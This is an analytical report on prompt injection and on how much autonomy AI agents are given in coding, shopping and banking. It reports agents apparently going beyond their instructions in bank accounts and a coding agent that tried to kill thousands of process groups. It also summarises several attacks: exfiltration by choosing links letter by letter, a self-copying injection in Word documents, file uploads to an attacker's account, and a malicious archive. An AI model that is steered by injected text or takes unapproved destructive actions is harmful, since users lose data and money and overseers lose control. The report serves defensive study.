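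The payment system also hides the user's card details from both the Dot and the shop, so injected text can't make the Dot leak them. After the user approves a purchase, the card network issues a token that stands in for the real card. An injection could still steer the Dot to a dishonest shop, and the user would then have to notice the problem on the approval screen.

Muse, Meta's free rival to Dots, launched on 8 September. It can keep comparing products after the user closes the app, but it needs the user's approval at checkout. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Muse needs this approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method.

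More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts by 21 October. That shows how many people tried the product, not how much authority they gave it. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives a better sign of real use, reporting that demand was high enough for Meta's chief executive to ask the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). That figure is at best a rough ceiling on the number of people with a Dot.

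OpenClaw, the agent that the altered version of Cline installed, is open-source software that people run on their own machines. No company can require an approval step, so the person running it decides what it may do without approval. OpenAI runs persistent agents of this kind internally, with sandboxing, monitoring, automatic review of actions and a separate identity for agents. Few people who install OpenClaw at home are likely to set up all of these safeguards.

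Some consumers may already let agents spend small sums without being asked. In *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*, Cohen (2026) mentions a financial adviser whose agent, from the startup Instinct, "automatically booked an Uber" to fit an upcoming flight.

### Auto mode and who approves a coding agent's actions

Claude Code used to ask the user before every file write and every shell command. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August, less than five months later. On 22 October, it said most of its other Claude apps would get the same default the following week. Enterprise customers would get the default later, after Anthropic had warned their administrators.

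In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the classifier is aimed at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and Claude can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the user's environment. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

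OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how it works with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it needs no approval. Without Auto-review, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. A reviewing agent approved 713 of these and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way forward in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so the user made three decisions instead of 720.

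By the end of April, this mode accounted for most of the Codex desktop app's token use within OpenAI. In July, Trajectory Labs ran an indirect injection test commissioned by Anthropic. Attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against Codex with Auto-review and in none against Claude models in auto mode. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

Most of what these agents do is harmless. But an agent in auto mode has high-stakes autonomy if it reads web pages or bug reports and can access something valuable.

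Many programmers had already stopped approving actions one by one. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had either used that setting or turned off prompts for shell commands. As of June, nearly half of users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was rising by about one percentage point a week. Auto mode added a reviewer for people who had turned the checks off.

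### How much the human approvals were worth

Claude Code users approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw. That rate alone doesn't show they were careless, since most commands are safe and OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99% of what it reviewed.

An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, swapped the command in one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous one. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them but not what for. They stopped the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The share the testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

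The results also show that a person would add little to the classifier. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers stopped 143, all but six of which auto mode had also blocked, so requiring both approvals would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, since the testers stopped about 5% of them, compared with about 14% of all commands.

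Real users may do better than these testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at risk. Anthropic was also testing its own product. An attacker who adapts would choose a command that looks like routine work, which should make both the classifier and the person less reliable. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, the classifier at first missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7%, though Anthropic had seen some of those attacks in advance.

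Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the flagging may have worked differently in the two groups.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. They probably reject many of those plans only because they want the work done differently. Even so, the difference favours designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent has to keep to its plan. Approving a plan gives much less protection in the ordinary agent loop, where the agent can depart from it.

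If human reviewers stop only about one in seven dangerous commands, then moving to automatic approval reduces safety less than it seems to, and some coding agents had something close to high-stakes autonomy well before August, even with every approval prompt turned on.

### Hours of work without a person

The longer an agent works, the less practical it is for a person to approve each action. Anthropic says auto mode makes it practical to leave Claude Opus 5 running for hours on large tasks. The self-driving vehicle company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has people review the finished code in the morning.

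Suppose an agent works overnight for eight hours and takes one action every ten seconds, for a total of 2,880 actions. At the rates in OpenAI's example, manual approval would interrupt the user about 207 times, or once every two minutes and twenty seconds. Auto-review would interrupt the user about once. Nobody can sleep with interruptions every few minutes, so a company that wants agents to work overnight has to give up manual approval.

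Reviewing an agent's work in the morning is a good way to catch bad code before anyone uses it, but it comes too late if the agent sent a password to a stranger overnight.

Companies have commercial reasons to accept agents' growing authority. Among Anthropic's team and enterprise customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review. Some of that difference may be because the most active programmers adopted auto mode first, but a manager who sees the figure will probably want the feature anyway.

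### Banks, brokers and shops

Agents have much less authority over money. Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America all block or limit outside agents in customers' accounts. Rick Wurster, Schwab's chief executive, said in October that the company might see a particular agent try to log in 30 to 50 times a week. He added that few clients seem interested in handing over their credentials.

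That count includes only the agents Schwab recognises, and an agent that logs in with a customer's password can look much like the customer. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 22 October that unvetted agents were reaching accounts at American banks. According to a summary in EconoTimes, *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026), customers had generally given the agents their login details, but some of the agents appeared to exceed their instructions. Agents may therefore have authority over accounts even at a bank that bans them.

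Robinhood took the opposite approach in May 2026, when it announced that customers could connect outside agents to their accounts to trade shares and make credit card purchases without the customer approving each transaction. An agent that does this while reading news sites or email has high-stakes autonomy. Cohen gives no figure for how many customers have connected one.

Schwab lets some clients trade through language models but doesn't let the models move money, because, in Wurster's words, "there is too much risk there to the client and to the firm". This is another case of confinement, since a hijacked agent could lose money on bad trades but couldn't send the balance to the attacker. The attacker might still profit by getting many agents to buy a stock the attacker already owned, but that is harder and leaves more evidence than a transfer. Schwab gives a Claude product for financial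 advisers read-only access.

Shops and airlines can also refuse to deal with agents that have a user's permission to buy. Amazon stops agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines announced in November that it would block them from booking tickets. OpenAI warns that fraud systems may also decline agents' legitimate purchases.

Outside finance, the clearest records concern software. Garner Health has made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, which changes how the company develops software but not who makes decisions about patients. Anthropic also uses auto mode by default for its own work with Claude Code, including on its computing infrastructure. In one session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. No attacker was involved, but the agent had enough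 access to do expensive damage, and only an automatic classifier prevented it.

### What has slowed the handover

Prompt injection has clearly led OpenAI to withhold authority from its agents. The o3 Operator system card lists user confirmations and Watch Mode among the measures against it. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned users against letting ChatGPT agent handle their email without oversight because a malicious message could trick it, The Decoder reported. OpenAI also describes the agent's pause before a purchase as a way for users to protect themselves from injection.

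Other reasons were more prominent in 2026. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), Altman attributed the limited first release of Dots to their computing cost and the need to learn how people would use them. OpenAI says greater efficiency made the December expansion possible. The banks say they are concerned about shared passwords and control over access, and injection is only one of the things that could go wrong with an agent they haven't vetted.

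None of these companies appears to have taken authority back from its agents because of prompt injection. They have usually added safeguards and then allowed the agents to do more. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but an experienced user in a hurry can ignore this advice.

Liability may hold back agents' purchases for longer than it held back their coding. Each approval in OpenAI's wallet creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy, and the user keeps the card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as over a defective item. It is less clear who should pay if a hostile page fools the agent into buying something the user never saw. Card companies will probably want an answer before they let agents buy without a record of the user's approval.

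But competition gives companies a reason to ask users for fewer approvals. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, so it will lose money whenever a user abandons a purchase at the approval screen. OpenAI takes no cut of sales for now, but its Dots compete with Muse, which is free and does many of the same things.

### Dates for the remaining steps

By July 2025, agents in consumer products could read content, take reversible actions, and take irreversible actions with approval. Agents can now take irreversible actions without approval in coding and at Robinhood. The later dates in the table are estimates.

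| Action without a person approving each one | Position in December 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Running commands on a programmer's computer | Default in Claude Code | August 2026 |
| Trading shares and paying by card through a broker | Robinhood allows it for customers who connect an agent | Announced May 2026 |
| Buying things under a spending cap, in a mass-market agent | Dots and Muse still require approval | Spring 2027 to mid-2028 |
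| Making high-stakes changes to production systems, as common practice | Possible, but Anthropic advises human review | 2027 to 2029 |
| Sending money to a new payee from an account at a large bank | Several large banks block outside agents | 2029 or later, if at all |

The range for capped purchases comes from two precedents. Auto mode took less than five months to go from preview to default. OpenAI launched its wallet on 13 November 2026, and at a similar pace it would allow purchases without approval by about April 2027. But OpenAI's agents have needed confirmation for purchases since at least May 2025, and that rule hasn't changed in 19 months. If it stays in place for another 19 months, it will last until July 2028.

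The earlier half of the range seems more likely. OpenAI already expects users to hand purchases over to agents entirely "over time", within limits on spending, categories or time periods. That is only an intention, but Robinhood has shown that a regulated company will offer something similar. A large, well-publicised theft through a hijacked shopping agent could push the date back by a year or more.

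Some companies may give agents high-stakes production work sooner, because the software already permits it and overnight agents are of limited use if they have to wait for a person to approve every important change. The estimate for bank transfers is the least certain. Large banks are adding restrictions, and a stolen transfer is often harder to recover than a card payment. Hospitals, utilities and government agencies face different regulators and different kinds of harm, so progress in coding and shopping is a poor guide to when they will give agents authority.

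## Precedents in computer security and the predictions of experts

If consumer agents start buying things without approval between spring 2027 and mid-2028, there are at most about 19 months left to solve prompt injection first. Older security problems suggest that this is very little time. SQL injection and buffer overflows both had proper fixes almost from the start, but those fixes took well over a decade to spread. Adversarial images and phishing have never had a general fix. Experts disagree about prompt injection less than it seems, because they often mean different things by "solved".

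| Problem | Widely known since | Principled fix | Time the fix took to spread | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 1998 | Parameterised queries, available from the start | Over a decade | Occasional large breaches through careless code |
| Buffer overflows | 1988 | Memory-safe languages, available from the start | Over three decades, still unfinished | Flaws in older code |
| Adversarial images | 2013 | None, except guarantees against tiny changes | – | Most of the problem |
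| Phishing | Mid-1990s | Security keys, for stolen passwords only | Over a decade, still unfinished | Deception that needs no password |

### SQL injection

Many websites look things up by sending a database a command in a language called SQL. In the 1990s, programmers often built the command by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, such as a customer's name. An attacker could type a piece of SQL in place of the name, and the database would run it. The fix, a parameterised query, leaves a gap in the command and sends the name separately:

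```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?
```

The database interprets the command before it reads the name, so nothing in the name can change the command. Database software already had this feature when a hacker magazine described the attack in 1998.

SQL injection did not peak until around 2010, according to David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A decade of breaches led to safer defaults, and David C says the attack is now rare on websites. But in 2023 a criminal group used it against MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and stole data from more than 2,000 organisations.

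According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the NCSC suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". David C now calls the comparison dangerous. A parameterised query only has to enforce the distinction a database already makes between commands and values. Language models make no such distinction, and training, filters and markers around untrusted text can only try to add one. Developers who expect a complete fix may add one of these defences and think the problem is solved. David C tells buyers to be wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and says that language models may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

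David C thinks prompt injection could follow the same timeline as SQL injection. SQL became a core part of websites before most of their owners had dealt with injection, and breaches followed. Companies are now building language models into most of their applications, and he expects a similar wave of breaches if they don't design for prompt injection.

David C is right about the model, but an agent also includes the software around it. CaMeL works much like a parameterised query, because text from an email can fill gaps in its program but can't add steps. It has the same limitation, because an email can contain a false address just as a website visitor can type someone else's name.

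But CaMeL sacrifices much more function than parameterised queries do. A customer's name never needs to act as a command, so a website loses nothing by using parameterised queries. People want agents partly to handle emails that make requests. With its policies enabled, CaMeL completed only about half of AgentDojo's tasks.

### Buffer overflows

A buffer overflow happens when a program reserves a fixed amount of memory for some input and then accepts more than fits. The excess overwrites adjacent memory, which may include the address of the code the program will run next. An attacker who changes that address can take control of the program. The Morris worm, which disabled a large part of the early internet in 1988, spread partly in this way.

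Memory-safe languages prevent this by checking that each write fits. They already existed in 1988, but programmers wrote operating systems and browsers in C and C++, which skip the check for speed. Over the next two decades, developers added partial defences instead. They placed secret values in memory to reveal overwriting, stopped the processor from running code in areas meant for data, and shuffled memory addresses so attackers couldn't predict them. Attackers responded by stringing together fragments of the program's own code, which the processor could still run.

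Memory-safe languages, the proper fix for memory-safety flaws, are now spreading. Google reported that these flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, after it began writing new code in such languages, including Rust.

The history of memory-safety bugs is probably the best guide to how companies will respond to prompt injection. Designs that confine agents exist, but they make agents less flexible, just as memory-safe languages made programs slower. So companies add partial defences, and attackers look for ways around each one.

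A July 2026 case that Willison describes closely resembles the attacks that reuse a program's own code. Anthropic had limited Claude's web tool to exact addresses that came from the user or a search, so that hostile text couldn't make Claude put private data into an address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by choosing links, all of which the tool was allowed to follow. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links.

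Prompt injection has a counterpart to the Morris worm. Håkon Måløy showed that hidden text in a Word document could make Microsoft's Copilot copy the same text into new documents, which could then infect others. Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem before Måløy published, but Willison says it still had no fix for the whole class of attack.

The history of buffer overflows also offers some hope, because it shows that partial defences can make attacks very expensive. In 2019, a broker offered up to $2.5 million for a complete attack on an Android phone, far more than most criminals could pay. Defences against prompt injection haven't made attacks that expensive. Gray Swan's longer-trained automated attacker needed fewer than eight attempts per success against two of Anthropic's newest models, even with probes running.

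### Adversarial images

In 2013, researchers found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel it. Many defences followed, and most failed. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past seven of nine defences from a single conference, six of them completely. Two years later, Carlini and others broke thirteen more. Carlini also co-wrote the 2025 paper whose adaptive attacks defeated twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks.

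Training on attacks has brought slow progress. On a standard test with small pictures, the best defence classified fewer than half of the attacked pictures correctly in 2017 and a little over 70% in 2024. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini says 70% is not much comfort because an attacker can try four times, and one attempt will probably work. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

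Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. Randomised smoothing, published in 2019, adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If a share p of the noisy copies gets that answer, no change smaller than R can alter the result, where

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the amount of noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, R is about 0.5. The method could guarantee the right answer against changes of this size for 49% of pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Such a change, spread evenly over a picture's roughly 150,000 colour values, would move each value by about a third of a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

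Prompt injection is harder to defend against in one respect, because the guarantee depends on measuring how much the attacker has changed the image, and someone who sends a hostile email can write anything. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) makes a similar argument about attacks on language models in general. Image researchers had a well-defined task to secure, but a general-purpose model has no single task and its attackers face few limits. The paper concludes that progress is becoming harder to track.

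In other respects, prompt injection is easier to deal with. Testers can usually check whether an agent forwarded an email, which is easier than judging whether an answer is "harmful". More importantly, an agent does harm through its tools, and ordinary software can withhold them. An image classifier only produces an answer, so the only way to confine it would be to ignore that answer. The history of adversarial images is therefore a strong reason to doubt that training alone will eliminate prompt injection, but it has little bearing on whether software can confine an agent.

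### Phishing

Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get people's passwords or money. It is still common after some 30 years of filters, warnings and staff training. The FBI received 193,407 complaints about phishing and related impersonation in 2024.

Security keys apply confinement to people, and they fix one part of the problem even when the person is fooled. A key is a small device that signs in only to the genuine address of a website, so a user tricked by a fake site can't give it a usable login. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that nobody had successfully phished any of its more than 85,000 employees' work accounts since it began requiring the keys in early 2017. The keys don't stop an employee from paying a false invoice, and the FBI recorded $2.77 billion in losses from business email fraud in 2024.

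Prompt injection resembles phishing when it relies on a false claim, like the one in the refund email, but not when the model mistakes a stranger's words for its user's. The Decoder adds that OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with scams shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to spot phishing but only the developer can repair a model. The objection is fair, but a developer can also improve every copy of an agent at once, which no employer can do with its staff.

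### How quickly a fix could spread

SQL injection and buffer overflows persisted because programmers were slow to adopt proper fixes that had been available from the beginning. In 2025, Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a design for defending against prompt injection. If such designs spread as slowly as parameterised queries, the fix for SQL injection, they would become normal in the late 2030s, long after agents are likely to be making purchases and changing production systems unsupervised.

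Progress may be faster this time. Thousands of website owners had to correct their own code, whereas Anthropic or OpenAI can update a product for everyone within days. Companies that build their own agents will probably be slower, since they are in much the same position as the website owners. Four cases are also too few for a reliable base rate, especially since people remember them for the trouble they caused and tend to forget problems that were fixed quickly.

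Even so, confinement would have to spread faster than either fix did to become standard by mid-2028. Eliminating prompt injection by then would be even less likely, since nobody yet knows how to do it.

### What companies and their critics predict

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. In the same post, it said it was "optimistic" about steadily reducing the risk and wanted people to trust an agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". Such a colleague is occasionally fooled, so OpenAI is aiming for a tolerable rate of successful attacks rather than none.

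The security writer Bruce Schneier has become more optimistic about defenses against prompt injection. In August 2025 he wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) still holds that preventing the attack is "impossible in the general case", but adds that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases." A reader objected that the paper Schneier linked to is about jailbreaks and doesn't prove that prevention is impossible. The formal results published so far don't prove it either, so for now it is accurate to say only that nobody knows how to prevent the attack in general.

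In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a contributor to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fogel also doubts some of the usual ways of limiting the damage. Lists of pre-approved commands sometimes helped attackers because they already included the commands the attackers needed. In other cases, the agent's own output changed the limits of the sandbox meant to contain it. Fogel recommends monitoring and automatic containment that work as fast as the agent.

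The Decoder suggested in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 "may have solved" prompt injection in browsers, based on its score of zero with auto mode on. Seven months earlier, the same publication had said the problem could be a "showstopper" for agents that act on their own across the web.

Anthropic's staff have made bolder statements than those in its documents. Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully", in a post quoted by Willison (2026). ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* notes that Cherny credited the attacks' near-zero success rate to the combination of the model, a probe and a restricted mode. Cat Wu told Willison at a conference that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Thariq Shihipar later wrote that the company's August article about auto mode should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". The article, to which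 Carlini contributed, says however that auto mode "does not eliminate risk".

These claims rest on a test in which Trajectory Labs never got an attack past auto mode, but the test was too easy to support them. Anthropic reports that the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against its latest models with permission checks off and no extra safeguards. If that figure covers all three models in the test, with 720 attempts on each, it amounts to two successful attacks, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older model and didn't adapt them to auto mode.

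Willison accepts that models have become much harder to attack. In June 2026, Willison discussed a public challenge in which about 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, trying to extract a secret, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, this result is consistent with a success rate of up to one in 2,000 emails. Willison still wouldn't recommend a production system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

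In August, after Anthropic published its results, Willison said that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval but called for more independent confirmation. One worry was a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a helper program that looks ordinary but is malicious. Later that month, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a related attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time. The agent downloaded an archive and ran code from it, without noticing that this would also run a malicious file in the archive. In some runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

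Willison later agreed with a reader that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never obeyed hostile instructions. The distinction matters for measuring prompt injection, but the user may lose the same files either way.

### Forecasts and an informal poll

Few predictions come with stated odds, and the most heavily traded one concerns jailbreaks. In 2024, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, known as Davidad, predicted that jailbreaks would be solved by the end of that year, citing a new defence called Circuit Breakers. Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money, opened the market *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* (2024). It would resolve "yes" if three experts of similar standing publicly agreed by the end of the year that jailbreaks had been solved in principle.

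AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks commented there that making language models robust looked "much easier" than it had been for image models. Models using Circuit Breakers and related techniques had so far survived a public contest, though another commenter noted that these models also refused to explain how to grow roses. By mid-December the odds were 4%, and in 2025 adaptive attacks beat Circuit Breakers every time. Informed people had expected far too much because of an impressive result against one group of attackers.

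A second Manifold market, *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking* ("SOTA" means state of the art), also covers prompt injection. It borrows a question from Carlini and requires that the model has been available for a while, that no research paper shows how to break it, and that people generally agree it is hard to break. The model doesn't have to be perfect. It is held to the standard of modern software such as Linux or Chrome, which is close to requiring a tolerable rate of successful attacks.

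In September 2025, the odds were as follows.

| Deadline (1 January) | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 22% |
| 2027 | 51% |
| 2028 | 57% |
| 2029 | 76% |
| 2030 | 83% |

These odds deserve little weight. Only seven people had traded, and the forecasts imply a 29% chance of success during 2026 but only 6% during 2027, which looks more like the result of thin trading than a considered view. The 2027 deadline is less than four weeks away and will almost certainly pass without such a model. Gray Swan's attacker succeeded in most scenarios even against Beam, one of the newest open-weight models.

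In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) invited people to put probabilities on about 30 such questions and offered to email them a reminder of their answers every January until 2030. Carlini complained that people tend to hold confident opinions about AI that are too vague to turn out wrong. Prediction markets on prompt injection have a related problem with ambiguous wording. In *Computer-use AI agent gets scammed / falls victim to a phishing attack*, a Manifold question about 2025, traders argued over whether clicking a hostile link should count or whether the agent had to lose money or login details.

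For *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, Jagielski (2025) asked more than 20 researchers at a machine-learning conference for the worst outcome of prompt injection they expected that year. About a dozen named malicious code written by a coding agent, and about as many named data theft. Jagielski remembered only one person mentioning defences, and took this as a sign that most expected no complete solution in 2025. This is weak evidence, because researchers asked about the worst outcome had little reason to bring up solutions.

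Some experts were less worried. Yiming Zhang guessed that damages would stay below $10 million in 2025, because people wouldn't give agents broad enough access. Javier Rando expected criminals to find other attacks more profitable and less work. The documented harm from that year is consistent with both predictions, though some thefts may have gone unnoticed.

Willison has been too pessimistic about timing. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) forecast a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within the year, but admitted that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing attack that did not happen. The name refers to the space shuttle lost in 1986 after NASA had got used to a known fault because earlier flights had survived it. The closest documented case so far in 2026 is the altered version of Cline, which did little damage. A year without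 a disaster may be no reassurance, as the Challenger argument implies, but this also means that such a year can never count as evidence against the argument.

### What people still disagree about

Most of the apparent conflict comes from different meanings of "solved". OpenAI's "never" refers to eliminating prompt injection, while The Decoder's "may have solved" refers to a low success rate on one set of browser attacks. Both can be right, and Schneier holds both views in the same post. David C is also pessimistic about elimination but recommends pursuing confinement.

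Commentators disagree about whether future models could resist prompt injection. David C argues that language models are confusable by nature. Fogel's advice applies "until" models and the software around them can enforce firm boundaries, which suggests that they might someday. The reader who challenged Schneier also thought that other architectures could work. Nobody has shown whether a capable model can be built to enforce such boundaries.

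The other disagreement is whether attacks now succeed rarely enough to let agents take irreversible actions without approval. Anthropic thinks they do for everyday coding, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Willison wants agents to run where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm. An adaptive attack by people outside Anthropic on the complete auto mode would do more to settle this than another test with fixed attacks.

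Most of these sources have something to gain. Anthropic benefits if customers feel able to leave its agents running, and OpenAI attracts less blame for a hijacked agent if it has warned that some attacks will work. Fogel works for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. The NCSC sells nothing, but a security agency is more likely to be criticised for missing a disaster than for being too cautious. Willison takes newsletter sponsorship but isn't selling a defence. The most credible statements are therefore those that go against the speaker's interest or record, such as Anthropic's warning that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and Willison's concession that attacks have become much harder.

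## Deploying agents if no general solution appears

Suppose nobody ever eliminates prompt injection, and attacks on a well-defended agent still succeed about once in a thousand attempts. That rate would be a minor business cost for an agent that shops under a spending cap, but ruinous for one that can move a company's funds. Anyone who deploys agents while prompt injection remains unsolved therefore has to limit the damage a successful attack can do. The usual method is to ask a person to approve each action, which works less well than most people assume.

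### What one success in a thousand costs

The expected yearly loss is

users × hostile items per user × success rate × loss per success

A hostile item is a web page, email or invoice containing an injection aimed at the agent. Nobody has published how many of these a typical agent encounters, so all the input values below are assumptions.

| | Shopping agent with a $100 cap | Agent that can move company funds |
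|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million people | 10,000 companies |
| Hostile items per user each year | 2 | 200 |
| Success rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Loss per success | $100 | $2 million |
| Successful attacks each year | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected loss per user | $0.20 | $400,000 |
| Expected loss in total | $2 million | $4 billion |

If each shopper spends $1,000 a year through the agent, the loss comes to 2 cents per $100 of purchases. Worldwide card fraud cost about 6.6 cents per $100 in 2023, according to the Nilson Report, a trade publication, so shops and card companies could absorb the loss. But few companies would pay $400,000 a year for an agent that does the work of an accounts clerk. Each company would also have an 18% chance each year of at least one $2 million theft.

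The company's agent gets a hundred times as many hostile items as the shopping agent because it is a better target. At this success rate, an attacker can expect to make 10 cents per hostile item from the shopping agent and $2,000 from the company's, so 200 items a year may be too low an estimate for the company's agent. Even with two items a year, the company's expected loss would be $4,000.

To cut its loss to $1,000 a year just by using a better model, the company would need the attack success rate to fall to one in 400,000. Testers would need about 1.2 million independent attempts without a success to show that the rate was that low.

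Published success rates are far from that. The next table applies the same assumptions to the July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs.

| Success rate | What it describes | Shopping agent, yearly loss per user | Company agent, chance of a theft within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | Recent Claude models with no extra safeguards | $0.18 | 16% |
| 0.42% | The highest rate consistent with no successes in 720 attempts, as with auto mode | $0.84 | 57% |
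| 5.83% | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | $11.66 | Over 99% |
| 19.03% | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | $38.06 | Over 99% |

An agent could get a perfect score in this test and still have a better-than-even chance of losing $2 million in a year, and adaptive attackers would probably succeed more often than the test's fixed attacks. For the shopping agent, any rate below about half a per cent would be affordable.

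### When one attack works on everyone

These totals don't show how the losses arrive. Suppose the shopping agent's users face two attack campaigns a year that each reach all 10 million of them. If each campaign fools one agent in a thousand, it costs $1 million, and the provider can budget for losses of $2 million a year.

But the agents all run on the same model, so a campaign might instead fool all of them or none. If one campaign in a thousand works, the expected loss is still $2 million a year, but it comes as a $1 billion loss about once in 500 years and no loss in the other years. A provider would have a 98% chance of having no losses in its first ten years, and could easily conclude that its agent is safe.

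The truth is probably somewhere in between. About half or more of Gray Swan's successful attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again when rerun, so an attacker who finds one good attack can expect to reuse it many times before the developer notices.

A cap on each user's spending doesn't limit the number of victims, so the provider can also cap what all its agents together spend with any one unfamiliar seller in a day. With that cap at $1 million, a campaign that sends every agent to the same fraudulent shop could steal $1 million on the first day instead of $1 billion. The attacker could open more shops, but that takes work and gives the provider and the card networks more chances to notice.

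### Two rules for limiting authority

The best-known rule is to avoid the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, the combination that made EchoLeak possible. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) advises removing at least one of the three and not relying on products that claim to detect most attacks.

The ability to send data out is usually the easiest capability to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released to most ChatGPT users in June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests. Willison likes this approach because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement, but he points out in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (Willison, 2026) that the mode's existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't give robust protection against a determined attacker.

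People can also easily miss ways that an agent can send data out. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only a short list of approved sites, but the list included Anthropic's own service. The security company PromptArmor showed that an injection could make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account on that service. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork needed approval to email anyone except its own user. But its emails to the user could contain images from outside sites, so opening such an email could leak links to the user's files.

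The trifecta covers only data theft, so it misses other dangers. Suppose an agent reads incoming mail and manages a company's files but cannot send anything out. It satisfies Willison's rule and is safe from data theft, but a hostile email could still make it delete the only copy of a contract.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is meant to cover such cases. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

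- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three properties should have a person supervising it, or some other reliable check. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, which could satisfy it by reading mail only from trusted senders (B and C), working in a test environment with no real data (A and C), or sending mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (A and B). The rule correctly flags the file-managing agent, which has all three properties.

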